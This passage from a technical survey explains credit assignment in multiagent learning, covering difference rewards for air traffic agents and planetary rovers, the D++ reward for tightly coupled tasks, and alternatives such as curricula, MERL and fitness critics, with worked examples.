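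The networks needed 10,000 simulated examples with random settings before the agents started to learn. In the largest test, 395 agents managed 14,295 flights between 400 airports over 1,000 episodes. Including the examples, this took about 11,000 simulation runs, compared with the 396,000 that exact difference rewards would have taken.

Agents with the estimated difference reward clearly outperformed those with the local or team reward, both in a simulation of US airspace and in the larger test. Agents with the local reward did very poorly in the larger test, which Proper and Tumer attribute to a lack of coordination. To check the networks, they also trained agents on the estimated G. These did about as well as agents trained on the true G, though slightly worse in the larger test. This is only indirect evidence that the difference rewards were accurate, because an error that is small compared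 with G can be large compared with one agent's effect on it. *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal* (Proper and Tumer, 2013) also applies such models to the bar problem and reports an improvement of nearly 200% over the team reward.

All these versions of G penalize traffic that exceeds capacity but still allow it. In *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, Curran, Agogino and Tumer turned to limits that traffic must not exceed. *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* describes a system in which a simple scheduler handles congestion while more than 35,000 learning agents reduce delay. Dividing the agents into partitions cut the computation by a factor of up to 1,000, and performance was 30% better than with the scheduler alone. Using more partitions makes the computation faster but less accurate.

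### Recorded traffic and real controllers

The FACET scenarios with 300 aircraft used artificial traffic. Later simulations added historical traffic from the Chicago and New York airspaces. Across both kinds of data, difference rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with the team reward and up to 90% compared with Monte Carlo estimation. These maximums don't show how large the gain was on historical traffic, because artificial traffic alone had already produced an 80% gain over the team reward.

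Using historical data tests the method on routes and busy periods that the experimenters did not arrange, which matters because the estimates depend on how many aircraft the agents share. But the data does not include how pilots, airlines and controllers would have responded to the agents' orders. The simulator has to generate those responses, so any error in it affects both the rewards and the final scores.

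The 2007 and 2008 agents also had no information about current weather or traffic. They repeated a scenario many times and learned which setting worked best in it, which is closer to planning for a known schedule than to managing traffic as conditions change. Proper and Tumer list adaptation to changing conditions as future work.

In *Learning Indirect Actions in Complex Domains*, Agogino and Tumer (2009) studied agents that make suggestions to human controllers, using historical New York traffic combined with simulation. Performance was up to 20% better than with human controllers alone, and the benefit shrank gradually as fewer controllers followed the suggestions. The scenarios differ too much for a direct comparison, but this gain is far smaller than the 85–90% gain over Monte Carlo estimation. Random search is probably a weak stand-in for how people manage air traffic.

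None of these studies reports that an air traffic authority has used the agents in operation. The FAA uses FACET, but as a simulator. Tumer and Agogino called their method "readily deployable" in 2007 because it fits existing routing procedures. A year later, Agogino and Tumer wrote that the FAA would not accept black-box solutions and that new algorithms would have to explain each decision.

In the position paper *Learning Agents for Air Traffic Coordination*, which cites work from 2013, Tumer still treats deployment as a future step. He writes that thousands of learning agents would first have to coordinate, make decisions that pilots and controllers can understand, and stay within safety limits when weather or human decisions change the situation.

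## Rovers that can each work alone

Finding out what each air traffic agent changed takes extra simulator runs or estimates, but for a team of exploring robots, a few distances can be enough. In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems* (2004), Agogino and Tumer simulated planetary rovers that drive around a flat area and observe points of interest, each with a value. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around an obstacle in time. In *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (2014), Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer therefore argue for teams of simple rovers that make their own decisions. Such a team can be in several places at once and carry on after losing a member.

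Any rover can observe any point, but an observation is worth less from further away, and only the closest one counts. The system objective is

G = Σ Vⱼ / δ(j, closest rover at time t), summed over all points j and time steps t,

where Vⱼ is the value of point j and δ is the squared distance between the point and the rover. In the experiments of 2004 and 2008, any distance below 5 units counts as 5, so δ is never less than 25. (The papers' formula for δ has "min" where this rule needs "max".)

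### Training one network per rover

Each rover has eight sensor readings, two for each quarter of its surroundings. One reading adds up the values of the points in that quarter, each divided by its squared distance from the rover. The other does the same for the rovers in that quarter, giving each a value of 1. A small neural network with ten hidden units turns the eight readings into a movement forwards or backwards and a movement sideways.

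The networks learn by cooperative coevolution, in which each rover has its own population of networks and a team consists of one network from each population. In the 2004 and 2008 experiments, training went as follows:

1. Each rover starts with ten networks.
2. For each trial, it selects the best network in its population 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
3. It adds a random number to every weight of the selected network.
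4. All the rovers drive for 15 time steps.
5. Each rover scores its network by the reward for the whole trial, adds it to the population and deletes the worst network.

Treating the whole team as a single candidate would be simpler to describe, but there are far too many possible teams to search. Discarding a bad team would also discard any good network in it. Separate populations avoid this loss only if each network's score reflects its own driving. With the team reward, a poor network can score well because the other rovers had a good trial.

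### The lead over the next-closest rover

To compute the difference reward, remove rover i and leave the others where they were. If another rover was closer to a point, the closest observation of that point stays the same and cancels out of the subtraction. If rover i was the closest, the next-closest rover, k, takes its place. The difference reward is therefore

Dᵢ = Σ [Vⱼ/δ(j, i) − Vⱼ/δ(j, k)],

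summed over the time steps and the points to which rover i was closest.

For example, suppose rover A is 5 units from a point with value 10, and rover B is 10 units from it. For this point and time step, the rewards are:

| | Rover A | Rover B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 25 | 100 |
| Local reward | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Team reward | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Difference reward | 0.3 | 0 |

If B also moves to within 5 units, its local reward rises to 0.4, but G stays the same. B's difference reward is still 0, because A's observation is just as good. Suppose another point, with value 3, is about 50 units away and has no rover near it. If B went there instead, its local reward, its difference reward and the increase in G would each be about 0.12. B therefore gets a higher local reward for joining A at the first point, even though only going to the second point would raise G and earn B a difference reward.

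When A and B are equally close to a point, both get a difference reward of 0 for it, even though the team has observed it. If both then leave at the same time, nobody observes it closely. Similarly, all four drivers in the earlier example could switch roads together and leave one road empty.

The 2004 paper also contains a shortened formula that omits the next-closest rover and gives the closest one the full V/δ. That version is not aligned with G, because a rover that became the closest by a small margin would receive the whole value of the observation, although G would hardly change. The 2008 article has the full formula.

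### What the rovers learned

The first 2004 test had ten rovers and used the same map in every trial. Fifteen points with value 3 and one with value 10 were to the left of the start, and another point with value 10 was to the right. Rovers with the local reward improved quickly and then stopped. Those with the team reward learned slowly but eventually overtook them. Rovers with the difference reward did best by a wide margin. When Agogino and Tumer made each observation reduce a point's value, all three groups scored lower, and the team-reward group's score fell the most.

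In the hardest test, 30 rovers faced 30 points with new random positions and values in every trial, so a network could not memorise a route and had to learn how to respond to its sensors. The difference reward again did best. The local reward did especially badly because rovers headed for the most valuable point nearby and left other points unobserved.

Agogino and Tumer report that the difference reward outperformed the team reward by up to 600% in this test. That percentage seems to compare the two groups' gains over rovers that moved at random, since the plotted scores all lie between about 1,100 and 1,450. For example, if random rovers scored 1,100, those with the team reward 1,150 and those with the difference reward 1,450, the gains would be 50 for the team reward and 350 for the difference reward. The gain would be 600% larger with the difference reward, but the total score would be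 only 26% higher.

*Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) reports gains of up to 400% over the team reward, again with random movement as the baseline. *Efficient Reward Functions for Adaptive Multi-rover Systems* (Tumer and Agogino, 2006) and *Evolving Multi Rover Systems in Dynamic and Noisy Environments* report the same figure for very similar experiments, so they add little independent evidence.

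The 2008 experiments varied the number of rovers from 5 to 70, with as many points as rovers. The difference reward's advantage grew with team size. In one version, the simulation never reset the rovers or the map. Every 15 steps, each point had a 2.5% chance of disappearing, and new points appeared at the same rate, so fewer than 1% of the original points would remain after 3,000 steps. With 30 rovers, performance rose at first and then declined under the local reward, but kept improving under the difference reward. With five rovers, the local reward did as well as the team reward because the rovers rarely got in each other's way.

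Agogino and Tumer also added random noise of up to 80% of the sensor values. Rovers with the difference reward lost the most performance but still did much better than the others. Rovers with the local reward did slightly better with more noise, because it kept them from learning some harmful behaviour. In their abstract, they say that the method's advantage grows as problems become larger, noisier or more limited in communication. The noise test doesn't support this in absolute terms, because the difference reward's lead shrank as noise increased.

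Limited communication had less effect. When rovers could detect others only within 4 units, about 1% of the area, the difference reward worked almost as well as before, and it got worse only when the range fell to 2 units. The limit hurt the team reward much more, because a rover that computes G from the few rovers it can detect is not computing the real G. The team reward beat the local reward only when the range was more than 20 units.

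A short range also makes the difference reward less accurate. Yliniemi and colleagues describe two rovers that observe the same point from opposite sides but are too far apart to detect each other, so each takes full credit for the observation. However, ignoring distant rovers removes noise. These two effects don't cancel at every range, and in the 2008 experiments the rovers performed worse with a range of 10 units than with a range of 5.

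Yliniemi and colleagues mapped where each reward was aligned with G in a layout similar to the first 2004 test. A rover has to leave the cluster on the left and cross empty ground to reach the valuable point on the right. The local reward penalised rovers for crossing part of this ground, even though the trip would help the team. Even with a detection range of 10 units, the difference reward had two corridors where moving towards the point raised both the reward and G.

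### Better partners during training

Even with a difference reward, a network's score depends on its partners. In the example above, A gets 0.3 for its observation if B is 10 units from the point, but 0 if B is as close as A. Populations that evolve together therefore tend to produce networks that work adequately with many partners, rather than the networks that would form the best team.

In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Colby and Tumer (2012) tried two remedies with teams of 10 to 100 rovers. In each generation, the algorithm makes a mutated copy of every network in each population, then forms teams by drawing one network at random from each population. It scores every network and selects which ones continue to the next generation.

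One remedy, called leniency, tests each network in several teams and keeps only its highest score. Networks started with ten teams each, and the number fell by one every 200 generations. The other remedy keeps a "hall of fame" of the best teams so far. Besides its ordinary difference reward, a network gets a score for replacing its counterpart in the best of these teams:

F = ½·Dᵢ + ½·[G(best team with i) − G(best team)].

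The second bracket is also a difference reward, but its default is the best team's original member instead of an absent rover. It indicates whether the network would improve a strong team, which the network's score in a randomly drawn team may not show.

In the rover task, the difference reward did better than the team reward, adding leniency helped a little, and adding the hall of fame helped most. The hall-of-fame version's lead over the team reward grew with team size. Across this task and another in which agents have to spread out, Colby and Tumer report improvements of up to 50% from the difference reward and up to 75% with the hall of fame. Their learning curves plot performance against generations. Leniency requires up to ten times as many simulations per generation, and the hall of fame also requires extra ones, so the curves don't show which method learns most from a fixed amount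 of computation.

### When an early move changes later ones

The formula for D removes a rover's entire path and keeps the paths of all the others. *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, by Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, illustrates this with two agents on a row of six squares. Each agent has two moves. Agent 1 starts on square 1 and agent 2 on square 4. A token worth 10 is on square 3, and one worth 5 is on square 6. An agent collects a token by moving onto its square.

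Suppose agent 1 moves right twice while agent 2 moves left and takes the token worth 10. Agent 2's local reward is 10, but its difference reward is 0. Without agent 2, agent 1 would have collected the same token one step later, so agent 2 gets 10 for the first step and −10 for the second. If agent 2 moves right twice instead, it collects the other token, its local and difference rewards are both 5, and G rises from 10 to 15. Agents using the local reward therefore stay at G = 10, while the difference reward makes the outcome with G = 15 an equilibrium.

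Keeping agent 1's path fixed is harmless in this study because each agent chooses its moves based only on its own position, so agent 1 would have made the same moves without agent 2. Rovers, however, have sensors that respond to other rovers, so removing one could change where the others drive.

Suppose rover B heads for a point with value 10 unless it detects another rover there, in which case it goes to a distant point with value 3. B can get within 5 units of either point. Rover A can get within 5 units of the smaller point but only within 6 units of the larger one. Ignoring the tiny contributions from distant points, A's options are:

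| A's choice | G | D with B's path kept | D with B's response simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger point; B goes to the smaller | 0.398 | 0.278 | −0.002 |
| Smaller point; B goes to the larger | 0.520 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

With B's path kept, A's reward is higher if A chooses the larger point, even though G is lower. The comparison leaves B at the smaller point, but without A, B would have observed the larger one better than A did. Simulating what B would do without A fixes this, because that doesn't depend on what A chose. But it takes an extra simulation for each rover, as in air traffic. Wolpert and Tumer's alternative of resetting everything a rover influenced would also remove B's response from the comparison. The rover experiments used the simple formula instead of either method, so their good results came from a reward that was only approximately aligned with G over a whole trial.

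In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer connect this difficulty with the ordinary problem of dividing credit among one agent's moves. They replace a single agent with a team of imaginary decision-makers, each choosing the action for one of the states the agent can be in. Removing a decision-maker stops the agent at that state, and the agent earns nothing from then on.

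Suppose an agent receives rewards of 1, 0, 4 and 2. Without the decision-maker responsible for the third action, only the first two rewards remain. That decision-maker's difference reward is therefore 4 + 2 = 6, the sum of all rewards from the third action onwards. Monte Carlo estimation, a standard method in reinforcement learning, would give the action the same credit.

Monte Carlo estimation must wait until the trial ends. If the designer leaves unknown future rewards out of the difference reward, only the immediate reward of 4 remains, and the agent learns to ignore the consequences of its actions. Estimating the future rewards instead gives the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action, which is the rule used in Q-learning, another standard method.

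For several agents, Agogino and Tumer propose a separate decision-maker for each combination of agent and state. Removing one decision-maker stops its agent from that time on, while the other agents continue. The subtracted term then includes everything the other agents still collect, an amount that depends on the task. The paper outlines this combined method but doesn't test it.

The average action is also harder to use as a default when agents act over many steps, because an agent that chooses among four moves at each of ten steps has about a million possible sequences. Tumer and colleagues averaged over only the latest move, and the resulting reward did no better than the one from the simpler default of removing the agent.

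### How bad can an equilibrium be?

If each rover's path is a fixed choice, the game has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Adding a rover to a larger team raises G by no more than adding it to a smaller one. In the example with A and B, an observation from 10 units away adds 0.1 to G if no other rover is near the point, but adds nothing if A is 5 units from it.

A theorem that Adrian Vetta published in 2002 applies to such games. It requires that G is zero without any agents, that adding an agent never lowers G, and that returns diminish as agents are added. Each agent must also receive at least its marginal contribution, and the rewards must not add up to more than G. Every pure equilibrium then reaches at least half of the best possible G, so the price of anarchy is at most 2.

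For difference rewards, the proof is short. Let a be the paths in an equilibrium and o the best possible paths. Imagine that the team could drive both sets of paths at once. This would be at least as good as o alone, so

G(o) ≤ G(a) + the gain from adding the paths in o to those in a.

Because returns diminish, adding rover i's path in o to the whole team's paths in a gains no more than adding it to the other rovers' paths alone. That second gain is the difference reward rover i would get for switching to that path, and in an equilibrium it can't exceed the rover's current difference reward. The total gain is therefore at most the sum of the current difference rewards. This sum is at most G(a), again because returns diminish, so G(o) ≤ 2·G(a).

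The rover task meets these conditions when paths are fixed. Without rovers there are no observations, so G is zero. An extra rover can reduce the closest distance to a point but never increase it. The closer the existing rovers are to the point, the less an extra one can add, and this still holds after summing over all points and time steps.

Difference rewards can still leave the team in a poor equilibrium. Suppose rover 1 can reach a point with value 10 or one with value 9, while rover 2 can reach the same point with value 10 or one with value 1. If rover 1 takes the 10 and rover 2 takes the 1, each from 5 units away, G is 0.44, and neither rover gains by switching alone. G would be highest, at 0.76, if rover 1 took the 9 and rover 2 took the 10 from the same distance. The equilibrium reaches 58% of this, which is within the theorem's limit.

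Local rewards have no such limit, because several rovers can receive credit for the same observation. If ten rovers choose between one point with value 10 and nine distant points with value 9 each, every rover prefers the first point, and the team gets only 11% of the best possible G.

The theorem helps explain why difference rewards avoid the worst crowding, but not why they beat the team reward, which has the same pure equilibria and therefore the same guarantee. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the networks reach an equilibrium, and it doesn't cover rovers that change their paths in response to each other. A guarantee of half the optimum is also weak here, because even random movement scored at least about three quarters as much as the best learned behaviour in the 2004 test with 30 rovers.

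Diminishing returns also require that a single rover can observe a point alone. If a point counts only when two rovers observe it together, the first adds nothing and the second adds the full value, so the guarantee no longer holds. The D++ reward is designed for such tasks.

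## Rovers that must observe together: the D++ reward

So far, any rover could observe a point alone, but many jobs need several robots at once. *The Power of Suggestion*, by Zerbel and Tumer, gives the example of a large table that takes at least three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift it before the others have discovered this action is doing the right thing, but the table doesn't move, so the agent gets no reward.

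The coupling requirement of a task is the number of agents that must act together before the task counts as done. In the coupled version of the rover task, a point counts only if the required number of rovers, m, are within its observation radius at the same time. Zerbel and Tumer use the objective

G = Σ Vⱼ·Nⱼ / d̄ⱼ, summed over all points j,

where Vⱼ is the value of the point and d̄ⱼ is the average distance of the m closest rovers. Nⱼ is 1 if all m are in range and 0 otherwise. The coupled task is still in use as a test for new methods, for example in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026). The examples below ignore distance, so a point with enough observers adds V to G and any other point adds nothing.

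### Why the difference reward stalls

If a point of value V needs three rovers, the difference reward depends on how many are there:

| Rovers at the point | Contribution to G | D of each rover there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | V | V |
| 4 or more | V | 0 |

With three rovers present, the team loses the observation if any one of them is missing, so each gets full credit. With four, the team can spare any one of them. (If distance counts, the three closest still get a small reward for being closer than the fourth.)

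The reward is still aligned with G in the first two rows. When a second rover joins the first, G and the second rover's reward both stay at 0. But a rover that has found a valuable point gets the same reward as one that has driven into empty ground, so the reward does not steer learning toward the valuable point.

Learning can start only after enough rovers have met by chance. Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016) point out in *D++* that this is unlikely, because enough agents must pick the right action at the right time. Suppose 12 untrained rovers wander about, and each independently has a 5% chance of being in range of a certain point at a given moment. At least one rover is in range 46% of the time, at least three are in range about 2% of the time, and at least six are in range only about once in 90,000 moments.

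One lucky meeting may not be enough either. In cooperative coevolution, a network that scored V for driving to the point can score 0 for doing the same in the next trial if its new partners go elsewhere.

The coupling requirement also creates equilibria in which the team earns nothing. Suppose three rovers are at three different points, each of which needs three observers. G is 0, and if one rover moves to another point, only two rovers are there, so G and the moving rover's reward both stay at 0. No rover gains by moving alone, although the team would earn V if all three met at one point. An equilibrium can therefore be worth 0 rather than at least half the optimum, under both the team reward and the difference reward.

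### Adding copies instead of removing the agent

Rahmattalabi and colleagues, who worked at Oregon State University, reversed the comparison. Their reward, D++, adds n copies of rover i, called counterfactual partners, instead of removing it:

D++(i, n) = [G(z with n copies of i added) − G(z)] / n.

The copies are always at rover i's position and take the same actions. Dividing by n gives a rover that needs one more partner a higher reward than one that needs several.

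Zerbel and Tumer note that the difference reward is the special case n = −1. Adding minus one copy of rover i means removing it, so the formula gives [G(z without i) − G(z)]/(−1), which equals Dᵢ with "absent" as the default.

D++ cannot replace D altogether. Once three rovers are at the point, further copies add nothing, so D++ would give each of them a reward of 0 for a successful observation. The full algorithm therefore uses both. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, describe it in these steps:

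1. Compute D for the rover.
2. Compute D++ with the largest number of copies, which is one less than the coupling requirement.
3. If this value is no larger than D, use D as the reward.
4. Otherwise, compute D++ with one copy, then with two, and so on. Use the first value that is higher than the one before it, where the value for zero copies counts as 0.

For a point that needs three rovers, the algorithm gives these rewards:

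| Rovers at the point | D | D++ with one copy | D++ with two copies | Reward of each rover there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | V/2 | V/2 |
| 2 | 0 | V | V/2 | V |
| 3 | V | 0 | 0 | V |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rover alone at the point has a D of 0. Adding two copies of it would raise G by V, so D++ with two copies is V/2. Because this is more than D, the algorithm starts again with one copy. One copy makes only a pair, which adds nothing to G, so the algorithm tries two copies and returns V/2. When two rovers are present, one copy completes the trio and each rover gets V. When three are present, D is larger than D++, and each rover again gets V.

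If a point needs six rovers, the reward rises more gradually as rovers gather there. A lone rover gets V/5, each of two rovers gets V/4, each of three gets V/3, each of four gets V/2, and each of five, with one partner missing, gets V. Rahmattalabi and colleagues call actions such as the lone rover's "stepping stones" because they bring the team closer to a success it has not yet had.

The extra comparisons take little computation in the rover task. For a coupling requirement of m, the algorithm needs at most m additional evaluations of G per rover, and each uses only the recorded paths and some distances. In air traffic, each evaluation would require another run of the simulator. The designer also needs a formula for G that gives the right value when hypothetical copies of an agent are added.

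The copies have no effect until a rover has found a point. In Zerbel and Tumer's first tests, a rover had to come within 3 units of a point on a map of 30 by 30 units. This zone covers about 3% of the map, and outside it D++ tells a rover no more than D does. D++ still helps because only one rover has to find the zone by chance, instead of three or six at the same time.

### What the first experiments found

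Rahmattalabi and colleagues trained neural networks by cooperative coevolution and compared the team reward, the difference reward and D++ in four set-ups:

| Rovers | Points | Observers that each point needs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of one type | 10 | 3 |
| 12 of one type | 10 | 6 |
| 9 of mixed types | 15 | One of each of three types |
| 9 of mixed types | 15 | Three of one type and one each of two others |

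They conclude that D++ outperformed both other rewards. Tighter coupling and mixed types made learning hard for rovers with the team or difference reward, while those with D++ could still learn high-scoring behaviour. Mixed teams seem to have scored much lower when a point needed five rovers, since the chart's scale ends at 14 instead of 50. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because nine rovers can form up to three groups of three but only one group of five.

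The charts for the mixed teams plot the score against the number of calls to G, up to 8,000. If each comparison counts as a call, this measure is fair to the simpler rewards, because D++ needs more evaluations per trial.

### When D++ rewards the worse choice

Stepping-stone rewards reduce alignment with the shared goal. Suppose two rovers are at a point worth 4, and none are at another worth 10. Each point needs three observers. A third rover can join the pair or go to the other point alone.

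| Third rover's choice | G | Difference reward | Reward from the D++ algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the pair at the point worth 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Go alone to the point worth 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A rover that goes alone receives a reward of 10/2 = 5, because two copies of it would complete the observation. If it joins the pair, its D is 4, and the algorithm keeps that value because further copies would add nothing. The rover therefore receives more for going alone, even though the team scores 4 less.

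The alignment proof doesn't apply to D++. The subtracted term is now G(z), which depends on the rover's own choice, and the other term contains copies of the rover. Both terms can change when the rover changes its choice, so D++ need not move in the same direction as G.

Dividing by n limits the problem. A lone rover prefers its own point to completing a group elsewhere only if its point is worth more than m − 1 times as much, which is twice as much when three observers are needed and five times as much when six are needed. But when only one partner is missing, the rover prefers its own point whenever that point is worth more. A rover in a pair at a point worth 10 gets 10, so it will not leave to complete a trio at a point worth 9, even if no third rover ever joins the pair.

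Switching back to D fixes the rovers' incentives at a single point. Each member of a complete trio gets V, so the trio stays together, while a fourth rover gets 0 and has a reason to look elsewhere. The switch doesn't fix comparisons between points, because a rover can be rewarded at one point for an observation that took place and at another for one that did not.

The switch can also discard real contributions. Suppose a rover first completes a trio at the point worth 4 and later reaches the point worth 10 alone, and G counts each observed point once per trial. Its D is 4, but its D++ with two copies is (14 − 4)/2 = 5, so it receives 5. It would also have received 5 if it had skipped the first point, even though the team would then have earned nothing.

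D++ also leaves some worthless equilibria in place. Suppose six rovers are split evenly among three points, and each point is worth 10 and needs three observers. G is 0, yet D++ gives every rover 10. A rover that joins another pair to complete a trio also gets 10, so no rover gains by moving. The plain difference reward works better here because it gives each rover 0 for staying and 10 for moving, so one rover moves and G rises to 10.

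### When misalignment helps

Zerbel and Tumer tested three rovers on a map with a point worth 10 on the left and a point worth 4 on the right. Each point needed all three rovers, and they had time to explore only one. The researchers repeated each test 30 times. With the team reward or the difference reward, the rovers did not coordinate consistently. With D++, they performed well, and whenever they coordinated, they ended up at the point worth 10.

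The misalignment may have contributed to this result. If all three rovers are at the point worth 4, a rover with the difference reward has no reason to leave, because its reward would drop from 4 to 0. With D++, it gets 5 for going to the other point alone. Its move lowers G from 4 to 0, but each of the two rovers left behind can now raise its own reward from 4 to 10 by following. Once one has followed, the last can raise its reward from 2 to 10, and the team reaches the best outcome. This is similar to how the local reward helped the two drivers who had swapped roads.

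The rovers' sensors respond more strongly to valuable points, so a simpler possible explanation is that more rovers met at the point worth 10 in the first place. Leaving early also helps only if the other two rovers can reach that point in time. If they cannot, the first rover still gets 5 for waiting there, and the team gets 0 instead of 4.

### Six rovers and two points

The second test had six rovers and the same two points, and each point needed all six rovers. Every run with the team reward or the difference reward failed. With D++, some teams learned to coordinate, but most ended up split between the two points.

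A divided team is unstable under the D++ rewards. With three rovers at each point, each rover at the point worth 10 gets 10/3 and each rover at the other gets 4/3. A rover that switches to the more valuable point would be one of four there and get 10/2 = 5. The same calculation shows that at least one rover gains by moving from every other split, until all six are at the same point.

The difficulty more likely lies in learning. A rover that goes to the point worth 10 gets a reward between 2 and 10, depending on where the other five went, and one that goes to the point worth 4 gets between 0.8 and 4. These ranges overlap, and the other five networks keep changing during training. D++ gives the rovers a signal where D gives none, but the signal is noisy.

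Zerbel and Tumer address this by adding a supervisor, which could be a person or a program, that prefers one point over the other. When a rover reaches the preferred point, the supervisor suggests imagined partners that complete the observation. At the other point, it suggests "null partners", which contribute nothing, so the stepping-stone reward there is 0.

| Reward | Three rovers, all three needed | Six rovers, all six needed |
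|---|---|---|
| Team reward or D | No consistent coordination | Every run failed |
| D++ | The point worth 10, or no coordination | Most teams split between the points |
| D++ with suggestions for the point worth 10 | That point in every run | That point, more reliably than with D++ alone |
| D++ with suggestions for the point worth 4 | That point in 83% of runs | Average score slightly higher than with D++ alone |

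The last entry shows how unreliable plain D++ was with six rovers. D++ teams scored about 10 when they succeeded, but their average was slightly lower than that of the teams that met at the point worth 4, and those teams could score no more than 4. The D++ teams therefore succeeded in at most about four runs out of ten.

Suggestions can also lead a team away from the best outcome. In the test with three rovers, they drew most teams to a point worth less than half as much as the best one, although the reward formula was the same. A supervisor with poor preferences can do this harm because the choice of imagined partners in D++ can change which action brings the highest reward. The choice of default action in a difference reward cannot.

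In a third test, six rovers faced five points on a 40-by-40-unit map, and each point again needed all six. Teams with D++ alone failed to coordinate. Suggestions helped somewhat, but the results were almost the same whether the supervisor preferred the points worth more than 5 or the others. Zerbel and Tumer attribute this to the difficulty of getting six rovers to coordinate at all.

A smaller change to D++ is to spread out the copies of the rover. Standard D++ places them all at the rover's own position, while Tumer, Bejarano and colleagues, in *Counterfactuals in a Multiagent Domain*, place them at several positions within a certain distance of it. This version performed somewhat better than standard D++ in a test with 20 rovers, ten points and a coupling requirement of five, but the researchers call for further tests to verify the result.

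### Starting with an easier task

Tumer also co-wrote three studies of other ways to deal with the lack of early rewards. Each used a different version of the rover task and none compared its method with D++, so their scores don't show which method is best.

The first approach changes the task. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019), in *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, describe tight coupling as a "causality dilemma", in which each agent can learn only after the others have learned to do the right thing. They therefore train the rovers on easier versions of the task first and keep the networks when the task gets harder.

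The final task had 30 rovers and eight points, and each point needed six observers. One curriculum raised this coupling requirement in stages. The rovers trained for 250 generations with a requirement of one, another 250 with two, and 500 each with three, four and five, before moving to six. The other curriculum kept the requirement at six but began with a small map. The rovers started near the centre, and the points lay along the edges or corners of a square that grew from 10 to 50 units wide in four steps of 500 generations.

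| Training | Score with the team reward | Score with the difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 0 | 0 |
| Rising coupling requirement | 9 | 14 |
| Growing map | 10 | 14 |

Over 50 runs, neither reward produced any learning without a curriculum. With one, the difference reward led to average scores 40–56% higher than the team reward did. Once the rovers had successes to learn from, the difference reward still removed noise, as it usually does.

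Both curricula took 2,000 generations before the rovers trained on the actual task, and the experimenters designed the stages by hand for each task. The coupling curriculum also changes how the rovers should behave, because they should spread out when one rover is enough to observe a point but have to gather when more are required. They probably retain the skill of driving to a point more than the choice of which point to visit. A curriculum also requires an adjustable simulator, but unlike D++, it leaves the final reward aligned with G.

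### Learning skills and teamwork separately

A second approach combines a local reward with the team reward without adding them together. Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*, argue that shaped rewards require task knowledge and manual tuning, and risk changing the problem the agents solve. The example with the points worth 4 and 10 shows how D++ can change the problem in this way.

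Their method, called MERL, runs two learning processes side by side. One evolves a population of ten teams and selects them by the team reward. The other trains the agents of another team by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps. In the rover task, the reward for this second process is minus the distance to the nearest point. Every so often, MERL copies the second process's team into the population in place of the weakest one. If the copied team's driving skills help the team reward, its descendants survive. Otherwise, selection removes them.

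Khadka and colleagues illustrate this with two rovers and two points that each need one observer. Rover 1 can reach both points but is closer to the second, while rover 2 can reach only the second. A gradient learner with the team reward learned nothing useful. With a mixture of the team and local rewards, rover 1 learned to drive but went to the second point, leaving the first unobserved. Evolution alone found the same poor solution. With MERL, the rovers used the local reward to learn to drive and the team reward to learn which point to choose.

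They then tested coupling requirements of one, three and seven, with the share of observed points as the team reward. At every level, MERL did much better than evolution alone and two gradient methods, MADDPG and a variant of it. The other methods' scores fell quickly once the requirement exceeded three. In one example with a requirement of three, MERL's rovers formed two groups of three and observed three of the four points. MADDPG's rovers, trained on a mixture of rewards, could find points but didn't form groups, and observed none.

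The experimenters also tried different weights for the mixture, but none led to progress on the coupled task. This supports their decision to keep the two rewards separate, although each method had only five runs.

MERL's evolutionary part keeps or discards whole teams, so it does not solve structural credit assignment. MERL reduces the problem by having the agents learn to drive from a local reward, outside evolution, so that evolution has to find only the teamwork. This works if the local reward teaches a useful skill. In another task, where an adversary tries to keep the agents from a target, selection discarded nearly all the copied networks, and evolution alone did slightly better than MERL.

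### Learning what a drive is usually worth

A third approach keeps the difference reward but estimates what the same behaviour would earn with other partners. In *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution*, Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer (2020) give each rover a second neural network, called a fitness critic, which assigns a value to each pair of sensor reading and action. The rover's own network is then scored by the average or highest of these values over a trial, instead of by the difference reward from that trial.

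The critic learns from stored trials with many different partners. Suppose driving to a certain point brings a difference reward of 4 in one trial out of ten and 0 in the rest because partners are missing. A critic that estimates the average will learn to give a network that drives there a score of about 0.4 in every trial, even when nobody else comes. Like D++, the critic can reward a rover that has arrived before its partners, but it bases this reward on past successes and needs no formula for G with imagined rovers.

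The main experiment had 15 rovers and four points worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the highest possible score was 10. The networks evolved for 5,000 generations. For comparison, some teams used the difference reward from a single trial, and others used its average over ten trials.

| Coupling requirement | Difference reward from one trial | Average over ten trials | Fitness critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Learned | Learned | Learned |
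| 4 | Poor scores | Better scores | Learned |
| 5 | Did not learn | Some learning | Learned, with higher scores |
| 6 | Did not learn | Did not learn | Learned |

Critics that used the highest value in a trial did better than those that used the average. Rockefeller and colleagues suspect that this optimism helped the rovers return to rare but valuable situations. They also tried MADDPG, which learned the task when only one rover was needed but failed at every requirement in the table.

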